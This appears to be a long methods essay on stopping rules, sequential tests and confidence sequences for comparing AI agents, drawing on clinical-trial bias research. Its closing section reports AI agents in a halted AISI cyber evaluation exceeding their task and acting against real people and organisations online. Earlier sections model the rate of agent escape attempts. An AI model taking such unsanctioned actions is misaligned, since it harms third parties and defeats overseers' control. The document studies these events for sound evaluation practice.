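Every check at which the evaluators would have stopped if the result had been striking enough counts as a look. Someone who checks a live average 40 times and stops at the 41st has taken 41 looks, even if they report only one test. Evaluators can keep the total error at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, McPherson put that threshold at 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

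Repeated looks also exaggerate real effects. After the first block, the difference between the arms has a standard error of about 11.5 percentage points, so only a gap of about 23 points or more is significant, compared with 11 or 12 points after all four blocks. If the instruction really added 5 points, the estimated effect in any run that stopped at the first look with a significant benefit would be more than four times the true effect.

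A stopping rule that depends on the outcomes can still do little harm if it responds to precision rather than effect size. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested AISI's optstop tool, which uses such a rule. Across nine test settings, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. These were scores for single models, not differences between arms.

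### The dispute over truncated clinical trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how much early stopping exaggerates effects in practice. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared two groups of trials on the same 63 questions: 91 that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work, and 424 that did not stop early. Specialists judged, without seeing the results, whether the trials were similar enough to compare.

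For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the completed ones. Relative risk is the rate of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so a lower figure means a larger benefit. The average ratio was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). At that ratio, if the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the truncated ones would show about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no statistically significant benefit.

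The gap was much larger in trials with fewer events, meaning outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 in truncated trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 in those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 in those with more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison itself in a set of letters, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that a trial's own results determined which group it belonged to. They compared this to moving patients who did well into the treatment group and then announcing that the treatment worked.

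Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that the same gap would appear among trials with no bias. If many teams ran all 240 rollouts of the invented evaluation without looking at the results early, a few would find a significant benefit by chance, and each of those would report a gain of at least 11 points. The other teams' gains would average slightly below zero. Comparing the two groups would show a large difference that early stopping had not caused.

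They also argued that bias is a property of a procedure, so assessing it requires averaging the estimates from every trial that follows the procedure, including those that run to completion. Goodman (2007), in *Stopping at nothing*, had already concluded that this average differs very little from the true effect. On this view, leaving truncated trials out of a combined analysis would itself introduce bias by removing the most favourable results.

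In reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori cited their second comparison, of the truncated trials with all trials on the same question, including the truncated ones. The ratio was 0.85, so a 20% reduction in risk across all the trials would appear as 32% in the truncated ones, still a substantial exaggeration. They added that real trials differ from idealised simulations because some researchers apply stopping rules loosely, and because an apparent success can discourage the later trials that would have corrected it.

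The objection to the 0.71 figure is sound, because that comparison measures the effect of sorting trials by their results as well as the effect of stopping early. But a reader who has only one truncated trial cannot average it with the trials that continued, and wants to know how far results like this one tend to be from the truth.

Simulations can answer that question because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with one interim look and a strict threshold. About 4.7% stopped early, and these overstated the reduction in risk by a median of 14.9 percentage points. Trials of the same kind that ran to their planned end and had a significant result overstated it by 5.3 points. Selecting significant results therefore exaggerates effects even without early stopping, but stopping early made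 the exaggeration almost three times as large.

*Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* (Freidlin and Korn, 2009) also used completed trials with positive results as the comparison, but found that stopping with at least half of the planned information had a negligible effect on the estimate. This result applies to trials that are large enough to detect the expected effect and have a well-designed monitoring plan. Liu and Garrison's typical truncated trial had only 72 events, and they assumed that half of the treatments had no effect. Their assumptions came from a panel of drug reviewers, and the exaggeration was larger when they assumed that fewer treatments worked.

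Much of the dispute had narrowed by the time Walter, Guyatt, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2019) published *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, which derives formulas for the bias in trials that stop early and in those that continue. Trials that stop early overestimate the benefit, especially when stopping was unlikely, and trials that continue underestimate it slightly. Across all trials with a stopping rule, the bias is usually less than 10% of the true benefit, and a combined analysis can give an essentially unbiased estimate.

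That conclusion depends on a planned stopping rule. Hughes and Pocock (1988), in *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials*, found a small median bias under planned rules but a "dramatic" one when researchers simply watched for a significant result and then stopped. An evaluator who stops an agent comparison because the live results look good is much closer to the second case.

None of these studies measured agent evaluations, so the sizes of their errors do not carry over directly, but small numbers of events matter here too. All 240 rollouts of the invented evaluation would produce about 96 failures, while Liu and Garrison needed about 250 events to keep the exaggeration below 5 points.

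### Stopping at the first alarming event

Evaluators may also stop because an agent has done something dangerous, such as escaping its test environment. AISI halted a cyber evaluation for safety reasons in July 2026. Stopping may well be right, but it makes the rate of the behaviour hard to estimate. Bassler and colleagues note that conclusions about harm are as open to bias from this kind of stopping as conclusions about benefit.

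Suppose an agent attempts an escape in 2% of rollouts, independently each time. Reviewers check the rollouts one by one and stop the run at the first attempt. If that attempt comes on rollout n, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1/n. Over many such runs, this estimate averages about 8%, four times the true rate.

The calculation starts with the probability that the first event comes on rollout n. With a true rate of p, the first n − 1 rollouts have to be clean and the next one must not be, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p. The average estimate is the sum, over every possible n, of this probability multiplied by 1/n:

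average estimate = Σ (1/n)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p = −p ln(p)/(1 − p)

The last step uses the standard result that the sum of qⁿ/n over all n ≥ 1 is −ln(1 − q). Here q is 1 − p, so the sum is −ln(p). For p = 0.02, the formula gives 0.02 × 3.912/0.98, or 8.0%.

Most of the excess comes from runs that stop almost immediately. One run in 50 has an event on its first rollout, so its estimate is 100%. About 10% of runs stop within the first five rollouts, but they contribute 4.5 of the 8 percentage points. The relative error is larger for rarer events, as the table shows.

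| True rate | Median rollout of first event | Average of events divided by rollouts | Ratio to true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 35 | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 69 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.69% | 6.9 |

Counting hours instead of rollouts does not help. Suppose events occur at a constant rate and the evaluation stops at the first one. The estimated rate is then one divided by the hours until that event, and the average of this estimate is infinite because a few very early stops produce enormous values.

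Evaluators can reduce the problem by waiting for more events, if that is safe. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published an unbiased estimator in 1945 for a run that stops at the r-th event, on rollout n:

estimated rate = (r − 1)/(n − 1)

The rule guarantees that the last rollout contains an event, so that rollout gives no information about how common events are. Haldane's formula removes it from both the event count and the rollout count. If the fifth event comes on rollout 201, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%, whereas dividing events by rollouts gives about 2.5%.

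The formula fails at r = 1. If the first event comes on a later rollout, the formula gives zero, even though the evaluators have just seen an event. If the event comes on the first rollout, the formula becomes 0/0. The only unbiased estimate at r = 1 is 100% if the event comes on the first rollout and 0% otherwise. It is correct on average, but no single estimate is useful.

An interval is more informative. If the first event comes on rollout 12, a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the stopping rule runs from about 0.2% to 28%. The event certainly happened, but the data fit both an agent that misbehaves once in 500 rollouts and one that misbehaves in a quarter of them.

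Pooling several runs also helps. If the true rate is 2% and 100 runs each stop at their first event, they will contain about 5,000 rollouts in total. Dividing 100 events by 5,000 rollouts gives the correct 2%, whereas averaging the 100 separate estimates would give about 8%.

In a real evaluation, many rollouts are still running when an event triggers the halt. Leaving them out raises the estimated rate further, while counting them as complete and clean lowers it, because some might have had an event later. Reviewers should read the partial traces, and may find that the event that triggered the halt was not the first.

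Stopping at the first event also makes the comparison between arms misleading, because one arm will have one event and the other none, whatever the true rates are. In the invented evaluation's original order, all the control rollouts came first, so Phase 2 would begin only if the control arm had finished without an event. After any halt in Phase 2, there would be no events in 120 control rollouts and one in a much smaller number of treatment rollouts. A team could easily blame the planning instruction for a pattern that the stopping rule made inevitable.

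### Giving up after a poor start

Clinical researchers also stop trials for futility, when the results so far suggest that continuing is unlikely to show a benefit. This tends to make the estimated benefit too low rather than too high, because a trial is more likely to stop when its early results are worse by chance.

Suppose an instruction to plan really adds 10 percentage points to the agent's success rate on both short and long tasks, and the evaluators abandon the interleaved run if the treatment arm is behind after the first block. With 30 rollouts per arm, they abandon about 15% of runs. In those runs, the treatment arm is about 7 points behind on average, so a useful instruction appears harmful.

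The runs that continue overstate the effect slightly. Their first blocks show an average gain of about 13 points, because the rule has removed the runs with the worst starts. The rule doesn't affect the other three blocks, which bring the final average down to about 10.7 points.

Stopping for futility does not add false claims of benefit if the team can only abandon the treatment at the interim look, but the team will miss some real effects. A team that tries many small changes to an agent may reasonably accept this, since it can use the saved rollouts to test other ideas. It should record that it stopped testing the change, since stopping early does not show that the change does not work.

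This error matters more in tests of dangerous abilities. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, and a team that stops there will miss the ability. For success rates below 1%, Optstop guards against this by treating its uncertainty interval as five times as wide when deciding whether to stop. The lowest success rate in the nine main tests was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately.

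Quick refusals can also cause a poor start, and a team checking for futility may then stop before the successful rollouts have finished.

### The stopping rule principle

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the approach taken so far, in which the interpretation of the same data depends on why the run stopped. According to the stopping rule principle, once the data are known, the rule that ended the run does not affect what we can infer from them about the quantity of interest.

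Suppose a team observes one escape attempt in 12 rollouts, on the last of them, and let p be the unknown rate of attempts per rollout. If the team had planned exactly 12 rollouts, the probability of exactly one attempt among them would be 12p(1 − p)¹¹. If it had planned to stop at the first attempt, the probability of stopping at rollout 12 would be p(1 − p)¹¹. Each expression, as a function of p, is called a likelihood. The two differ only by the factor 12, which does not depend on p.

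Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the run, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels the factor of 12, so both plans lead to the same conclusion. An evaluator whose prior is equivalent to having seen one event in 50 earlier rollouts would estimate 2 in 62, or 3.2%, under either plan.

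In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a long review of a book by Armitage, Anscombe (1963) argued that the likelihood should guide the interpretation of a trial's data, and that error rates over imagined repetitions of the trial are inappropriate for this purpose.

The principle applies only if the evaluation meets certain conditions. The likelihood must correctly describe how the data arose. The decision to stop can depend on the recorded data, but not on other information about the outcomes. An operator violates this condition by stopping after reading the traces of failing in-flight rollouts and then analysing only the finished scores. The evaluators also need a prior that they did not adjust to fit the result. Finally, they must include all the data, so the principle does not apply when a team reports only its successful runs.

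Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by how often it would be wrong over many repetitions, object that the principle allows a determined experimenter to reach a false conclusion. The experimenter could keep adding rollouts until a 95% interval excluded zero, which eventually happens with unlimited data even if there is no effect. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally plausible, would calculate the same interval and ignore why the experimenter stopped.

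Bayesians reply that a flat prior poorly describes what the evaluators believe, because it gives no special weight to an effect of exactly zero, although many small changes to a prompt do almost nothing. Suppose the evaluators instead compare the hypothesis of no effect with a stated range of possible effects. If the true effect is zero, the probability that the data ever become 20 times as likely under the alternative as under no effect is at most 5%, however often the evaluators look. Some anytime-valid methods rely on the same bound.

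This reply answers part of the objection, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the prior. For the run that stopped at rollout 12, a flat prior on the escape rate gives an estimate of 2 in 14, or 14%, instead of 3.2%. A run that halts at the first event provides too little data to correct a poor prior, so readers who disagree about the prior will disagree about the rate. A regulator judging evaluations from many developers also has good reason to care how often a procedure would raise false alarms if it were repeated.

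Even if we accept the principle completely, it does not make the original halted evaluation sound, because the treatment arm had finished 30 short rollouts and no long ones. The principle concerns the decision to stop and does not make short tasks representative of long ones.

A careless Bayesian analysis would treat the 24 successes in 30 rollouts as evidence about a single success rate. With a flat prior, it would estimate the treatment arm's overall rate at 78%, with a 95% interval from roughly 62% to 90%, which excludes the true rate of 60%. The mistake is in the likelihood, which assumes every rollout has the same chance of success.

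A better model gives short and long tasks separate success rates. The data then inform only the rate for short tasks, and the estimate for long tasks depends entirely on the prior. With flat priors on both, the estimate for the full set of tasks is 64%, with an interval from about 40% to 90%. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the long tasks.

Pilditch's tool is Bayesian throughout and has the same limit. It requires a random task order and exchangeable results within each group, which means that the order of the results carries no information. The halted treatment arm fails both conditions because its short tasks, which are easier, finished first. The evaluators could narrow the interval with a stronger prior, for example by assuming that planning changes the success rate on long tasks by at most 10 points, but the narrower interval would come from that assumption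 and not from the 30 rollouts.

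## Rules that allow a comparison to stop early

A team can stop a comparison as soon as the results look clear and still keep its false positive rate at 5%, but only if it chose the stopping rule before the first rollout and the rule accounts for every time the team checks the results. The rule must require stronger evidence at early checks than a single test at the end would.

### What the rule has to fix

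An early look includes only the tasks that have run by then, so the first step in designing a stopping rule is to decide the order of the tasks. In the interleaved version of the invented evaluation, the team would assign tasks to blocks at random and count a block only when all 60 of its rollouts have ended. If the team instead counted each pair of rollouts as soon as it finished, early looks would overrepresent short tasks, and a correction for repeated looks would not remove that bias.

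The team also has to decide when it will look at the results, for example after every block. It then needs a threshold that combines the smallest gain worth acting on, such as 5 percentage points, with the strength of evidence required, such as a 5% chance of declaring a gain that does not exist.

A list of required task groups prevents the team from stopping when only a narrow part of the evaluation has finished. The groups have to be based on something known before the run, such as a task's expected length, application or code repository.

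The last item is which results count as undecided. Without that category, a team that runs out of money has to choose between "better" and "not better" on evidence that may support neither.

### Sequential tests and wider early intervals

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control during the Second World War. The test compares two hypotheses after every result. In the interleaved evaluation, a result is a pair of rollouts of the same task, one control and one treatment. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail do not favour either arm, so the test uses only discordant pairs, in which one succeeds and the other fails. If the planning instruction has no effect, the treatment rollout is the one that succeeds in half of the discordant pairs on average.

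Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that the treatment arm wins 70% of them. About two in five pairs are discordant here, so this corresponds to a gain of 16 percentage points. A win is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely under the alternative as under no effect, and a loss is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. The evaluators multiply these ratios together as the pairs arrive. If α is the tolerated chance of a false positive and β the tolerated chance of missing the effect, Wald's limits are:

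accept the alternative if the product ≥ (1 − β)/α

accept no effect if the product ≤ β/(1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The test reaches the upper limit after nine straight wins or the lower limit after four straight losses. If the instruction has no effect, the test stops after fewer than 20 discordant pairs on average, compared with about 37 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. But the evaluators must specify the alternative hypothesis in advance, and the run can become very long if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses.

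Clinical researchers usually look at their data only a few times during a trial, and group-sequential boundaries suit that schedule. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same threshold at every look, which for four looks is a p-value below about 1.8%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version requires a p-value below about 0.005% at the first of four looks and relaxes to 4.3% at the last. Both keep the total false positive rate at 5%, whereas testing at 5% at all four looks raises it to 12.6%.

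With a confidence sequence, evaluators don't have to schedule when they look at the results. It is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, give a formula for one such sequence. After t results, the interval extends this far on either side of the average:

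half-width = σ √[ (2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²)) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results and α is 5%. The team has to choose ρ beforehand, and it sets the sample size at which the sequence is most efficient. In the invented evaluation, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.63, and setting ρ to 0.25 makes the sequence most efficient at around 120 pairs, the size of the full run. The table compares the resulting intervals, in percentage points, with those from the other methods.

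| Pairs completed | Ordinary 95% interval | Pocock, four looks | O'Brien–Fleming, four looks | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±23 | ±27 | ±47 | ±38 |
| 60 | ±16 | ±19 | ±23 | ±25 |
| 90 | ±13 | ±16 | ±16 | ±20 |
| 120 | ±11 | ±14 | ±12 | ±18 |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes it very hard to stop after the first block, but loses almost no statistical power if the run finishes. The confidence sequence is still about 55% wider than the ordinary interval at the end, because it allows a look after every pair and sets no maximum number of pairs. Its guarantee is also asymptotic, so it is only approximate for a sample as small as 30 pairs.

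### Anytime-valid methods in practice

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) calls for sequential testing in model evaluation because ranking models, selecting one and testing during development need different amounts of data. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on more efficient benchmarking and concludes that how much testing can be skipped depends on how close the models are. Comparing closely matched models may require almost the full benchmark.

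*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most direct application to a changed agent. It studies agents that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of tasks. PACE replaces that rule with a bet on each change. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the changed agent at every discordant pair. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20.

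If the change does not help, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks the results. Reaching 20 takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss. The stake equals Wald's product with an alternative of 75%, but PACE has no lower limit and rejects the change if the tasks run out before the stake reaches 20.

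ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models. When no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied randomly, the simple rule of keeping any change that raised the score adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. A check on separate problems classed 72% to 100% of these changes as useless or harmful, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run. In another test, which included one edit known to help, PACE adopted only that edit and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. These results come from three to five repetitions with one family of models.

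PACE can also miss real gains. When the helpful edit added only about 18 points, PACE captured 14 on average. If each bet is half the stake, the stake tends to grow only when the changed agent wins more than 63% of discordant pairs. If planning added 10 points on every task in the invented evaluation, the treatment arm would win almost exactly 63% of those pairs, and PACE would adopt the instruction in fewer than half of full-length runs. A smaller bet would work better for small effects, but the evaluators would have to choose it in advance.

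The guarantee applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests hundreds of useless changes will still adopt some. The guarantee also requires each pair to be a fair bet given the earlier ones. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether vision-language models understand price charts, combines each group of related pairs into one score before betting. Evaluators could do the same with the two attempts at each task in the invented evaluation, since planning may help on some tasks and hurt on others.

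Li and colleagues tested confidence sequences on poker, where luck can hide a difference in skill for thousands of hands. They corrected each result for luck by comparing what happened with the average of what could have happened, based on the known probabilities of the cards and of the agent's own actions. Across 15 language-model agents and 71,439 hands, this reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Without the correction, the asymptotic confidence sequence needed a median of 74 times as many hands to estimate an agent's winnings to within one big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets.

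With a confidence sequence designed to be exact at every sample size, the same comparison gave a factor of only 1.37. The width of the exact version depends on the largest possible result as well as the observed variance, so if results lie between −B and B, its half-width after t results cannot fall below 4B ln(2/α)/t. For the pass-or-fail differences in the invented evaluation, B is 1, so the half-width is at least 49 points after 30 pairs and 12 points after 120. The factor of 74 is also unlikely to carry over to most agent tasks, because a poker evaluator knows the deck, whereas nobody knows the probability that a website will time out.

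In a simulated leaderboard, evaluators who watched an ordinary interval and stopped at the first favourable result declared a difference in 61% of cases where none existed. Using a confidence sequence, which corrects for repeated looks, at the same stopping points removed essentially all of these false claims. When monitoring continued under the confidence sequence's own stopping rule, it detected a true difference of 0.2 big blinds per hand in every case within 5,000 hands, and a difference of 0.1 in 81% of cases.

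Other methods choose which items to evaluate next. *CELEUS* (2026) selects the most informative questions and uses predictions for the rest. To keep this selection from biasing the score, it weights the correction from each new result by the inverse of that question's probability of selection. This requires every remaining question to have some chance of being selected. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored questions than the methods it was compared with.

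The method reduces only the scoring, because the model under test first answers every question in the pool. For agents, the rollouts are often the main expense, so the method would be more useful for choosing which finished traces people should review. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive with more elaborate selection, although their experiments used only synthetic data.

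### A comparison policy with four verdicts

Controlling the error from repeated looks at the results does not make the tasks representative. ZayxShawn notes that PACE cannot detect improvements on tasks its test set lacks. *ParEvalLayer* addresses this by first checking which tasks have run and only then using the score.

The system compares two agents, A and B, on the tasks they share. Each agent's score on task i, Yᵢ, is between 0 and 1, and the paired difference is Dᵢ = Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B). The partial result is the average of these differences over the tasks completed so far. The team decides in advance on the required improvement δ, the task order, the task groups, the limit on tasks or resources, and the acceptable rates of error and indecision.

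The coverage rule requires each group to appear roughly in proportion to its size among the shared tasks. If 100 tasks are split into groups of 50, 30 and 20, an evaluation that stops after 20 tasks needs at least 10, 6 and 4 from those groups. More generally, if k of the N tasks have run, a group of n tasks needs at least kn/N of its tasks to have run, rounded down, and always at least one. If there are so many small groups that the minimums add up to more than k, the system cannot reach a final verdict.

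Once the evaluation meets the coverage rule, the system estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws several hundred samples with replacement from the observed differences, each the same size as the original set, and calculates the average of each sample. If A's observed advantage exceeds δ, the tail is the share of these averages at or below δ. Otherwise, it is the share above δ. A tail of 5% or less is enough for a final verdict.

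There are four possible actions:

- Promote: A is better than B by more than δ.
- Reject: A is not better than B by more than δ.
- Continue: the evaluation has not reached its limit, so more tasks should run.
- Abstain: the evaluation has reached its limit without enough coverage or evidence.

A rejection therefore needs evidence too. If two agents are equally good and δ is zero, the usual result is abstention, because the data rarely show convincingly that either is ahead.

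### How early the policy could decide

*ParEvalLayer* tested the policy on completed public benchmark data by hiding the later outcomes, applying the policy at successive limits and comparing each final verdict with the complete data. A limit counted as sufficient if false promotions, false rejections and verdicts without proper coverage each stayed at or below 5%, and no more than 25% of comparisons remained undecided. The table gives the smallest sufficient share of tasks, tested in steps of 5 percentage points. Each pair of agents counts twice, once in each direction.

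| Benchmark | Agents' work | Comparisons | Any improvement (δ = 0) | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Using apps | 306 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Controlling a desktop | 56 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 12 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 156 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | 552 | Not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

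The policy needed more data on the two software benchmarks mainly because it left too many comparisons undecided. With δ at zero and a quarter of the tasks complete, it met its error and coverage targets on both, but left 56% of comparisons undecided on SWE-bench Lite and 94% on SWE-bench Verified. Counting only the decided comparisons would have made the policy look accurate while hiding how rarely it reached a verdict.

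The share of tasks that is enough to stop early also depends on the evidence threshold. On AppWorld, allowing a bootstrap tail of 10% lowered that share from 15% to 10%, and allowing only 2% raised it to 25%. Measuring the limit by elapsed time did not help on Terminal-Bench, where about 36% of comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the time had passed.

Running the cheapest tasks first produced the clearest failure. On τ-bench, a variant that did this and always had to give a verdict completed a quarter of the tasks for about 12% of the tested agent's full cost. It failed the coverage rule every time. In the complete data, one agent led by more than 5 points in five comparisons, and the cheap-first variant wrongly rejected four of them, including both with leads of more than 10 points. The grid contains only 12 comparisons, so these counts do not establish a general error rate, but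 they show that running cheap tasks first can distort a comparison on real data, much as finishing short tasks first does in the invented evaluation.

A verdict can also agree with the complete data and still be wrong about the agents. In the invented evaluation, the instruction has no effect, but if all 240 rollouts finished, the treatment arm would be ahead by chance in nearly half of all repetitions. A replay with δ at zero would count "promote" as correct in each of those cases.

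*ParEvalLayer* states that its replays do not establish a guarantee for stopping a live evaluation. A live service would need to fix its task order and stopping rule before the run, keep complete resource logs, and set explicit policies for retries and scorer failures. It would also need repeated attempts to separate variation between tasks from variation between runs. The bootstrap check does not correct for repeated looks at the results, so a team that wanted to stop at the first favourable look would have to replace the check with a sequential test or a confidence sequence.

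### Stopping when an estimate is precise

AISI's optstop tool stops when a score is precise enough, whether the score is high or low. It calculates a 97% credible interval, which contains the true value with 97% probability according to the model and prior. With the setting used in its main tests, it stops when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide.

The tool applies this rule to the repeated attempts at each task and to groups of tasks. For a group, it uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each task its own success rate but assumes that the rates in a group are related. Results from the other tasks therefore help estimate the success rate of a task with few attempts, and the model can combine tasks that stopped after different numbers of attempts.

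The savings Pilditch reported ranged from 57% to 97%. They averaged 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous scores, because a continuous score carries more information per attempt. Each of the nine test settings had about 2,000 planned attempts, so a small agent evaluation would save much less. In the invented evaluation, each arm would need at least 1,500 rollouts to reach an interval 5 points wide, but the full plan has 120.

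A second rule ends the run when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. This avoids collecting data that would add little precision, but the estimate may still be too imprecise for the decision. A report should therefore give the final interval and the rule that ended the run.

For success rates below 1%, the safeguard that widens the interval fivefold also makes this second rule five times as strict.

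The optstop tool assumes that the order of results within a group carries no information. Changing the model during the run breaks this assumption, because early and late results then come from different systems, and a narrow interval around their average may describe neither. Choosing each task based on earlier results also breaks it, because the completed tasks are no longer a random selection. CELEUS can choose tasks this way because it records the selection probabilities and corrects for them, which optstop does not do.

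A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. AISI suggests trying the tool on a finished evaluation first, then in a "shadow mode" that records when the tool would have stopped the run but lets it finish.

If a team applies optstop separately to each arm of a comparison, the arms could stop on different tasks and the team would lose the benefit of pairing. Applying one rule to the paired differences would be better.

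### After an unplanned halt

If a team fixes a confidence sequence before the run, including its tuning parameter and the task order, the coverage guarantee still holds when a power failure stops the run early. The team can then report the interval for the pairs completed in the planned order. Choosing a method after the halt does not provide the same guarantee.

Suppose the interleaved run halts unexpectedly after its first block, with the treatment arm 25 points ahead. That gap is significant if the team had planned a single test at 30 pairs, because the ordinary interval extends only 23 points either way. It is not significant under Pocock's boundary, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary or the confidence sequence. The scores are identical in all four cases, but significance also depends on what the team would have done at other looks or with other results, which can't be learned from the scores.

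An anytime-valid method does not solve this problem if the team chooses its settings after seeing the results. If the treatment arm wins all six discordant pairs, PACE's stake grows to 11 with a 50% bet, which is not enough to adopt the change. With a 90% bet, the stake grows to 47, which is enough. Either bet keeps the false positive rate at 5%, but only if the team fixes it beforehand.

The missing outcomes are a separate problem, because all these methods assume that results enter the analysis in the planned order or with known probabilities. Weighting cannot solve this for the original halted run, which has no results from long treatment rollouts to weight.

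The coverage check remains useful because it describes the completed tasks and does not depend on an error rate. In the original run, 30 short tasks and no long ones have outcomes in both arms. A proportional rule would require 15 of each, so the comparison would fail.

At the interleaved run's original halt, 65 minutes into the second block, both arms have outcomes for 30 short tasks and 15 long ones. A proportional rule for 45 tasks would require at least 22 of each, so the full set of completed pairs fails. The first block passes on its own, with 15 of each. That block gives the team a representative set of tasks for a cautious estimate, although the halt still doesn't count as a planned look.

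The evaluators should take the groups and their shares from the planned set, because if they define groups after seeing the results, they can probably find a division that passes the check.

Evaluators can also still call the comparison undecided, since declining to name a winner cannot create a false claim of improvement. But a team that does this only when the treatment arm is behind can hide an unwelcome result. Evaluators should therefore publish the partial scores and the bounds along with the verdict, and name the missing task groups.

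## The cyber evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute halted in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI halted an evaluation that compared a cyber range already in use with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents based on seven models had made 122 attempts, or rollouts. After a security alert that morning, the team discovered that some agents had gone beyond their task since 25 July and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI terminated all the rollouts within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

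AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The agents had not escaped from their test environment.

### What AISI published about the 122 rollouts

Most of the unsanctioned actions came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of that model's 43 rollouts, which matches AISI's totals. Subtracting the model's figures from those totals gives the figures for the other five models.

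| Model | Rollouts | Rollouts with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These counts describe the agents' conduct. To compare the ranges, an evaluator would also need to know how many rollouts were planned, how many had ended on their own by 28 July, and how many each model made on each range. AISI's post gives none of these figures, so readers can't use it to calculate worst-case bounds.

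Some of the rollouts that AISI cut off were probably long. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a timeline from AISI's technical report in which one agent's attack lasts 34.5 hours. If other rollouts took as long, any that started on or after 27 July would still have been running at the halt.

For a finished range evaluation, AISI reports how far agents got. Its results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, show progress through the stages of an attack as the token budget grows to 100 million. A terminated rollout can be scored the same way, but the score partly reflects how long the agent had. Suppose an old and a new range each have 20 steps, and agents complete one step an hour on the old range and one every two hours on the new one. If AISI halted both after ten hours, the scores would be 10 steps and 5, even if every agent would eventually have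 finished.

In some rollouts, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its permitted scope. If this happened more often on one range, that range would look harder even in a complete evaluation.

AISI does not appear to have published the comparison on its blog. By 26 October, it had listed eight posts after the incident report, none with the comparison in its title or summary. Finishing the comparison now would mean running both ranges again, because AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has an intended solution. New rollouts on one range would not be comparable with old ones on the other.

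### Whether Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour

Traces are best suited to showing that a behaviour occurred, and in this case there is also evidence outside the traces. GitHub, where much of the behaviour took place, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. One of the people an agent targeted saw through the attempt and refused to cooperate.

The difference between the models is less certain. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its rollouts (9 of 43) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% (1 of 35). By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the ten affected rollouts between the two models at least this unevenly about 2% of the time (two-sided p = 0.02).

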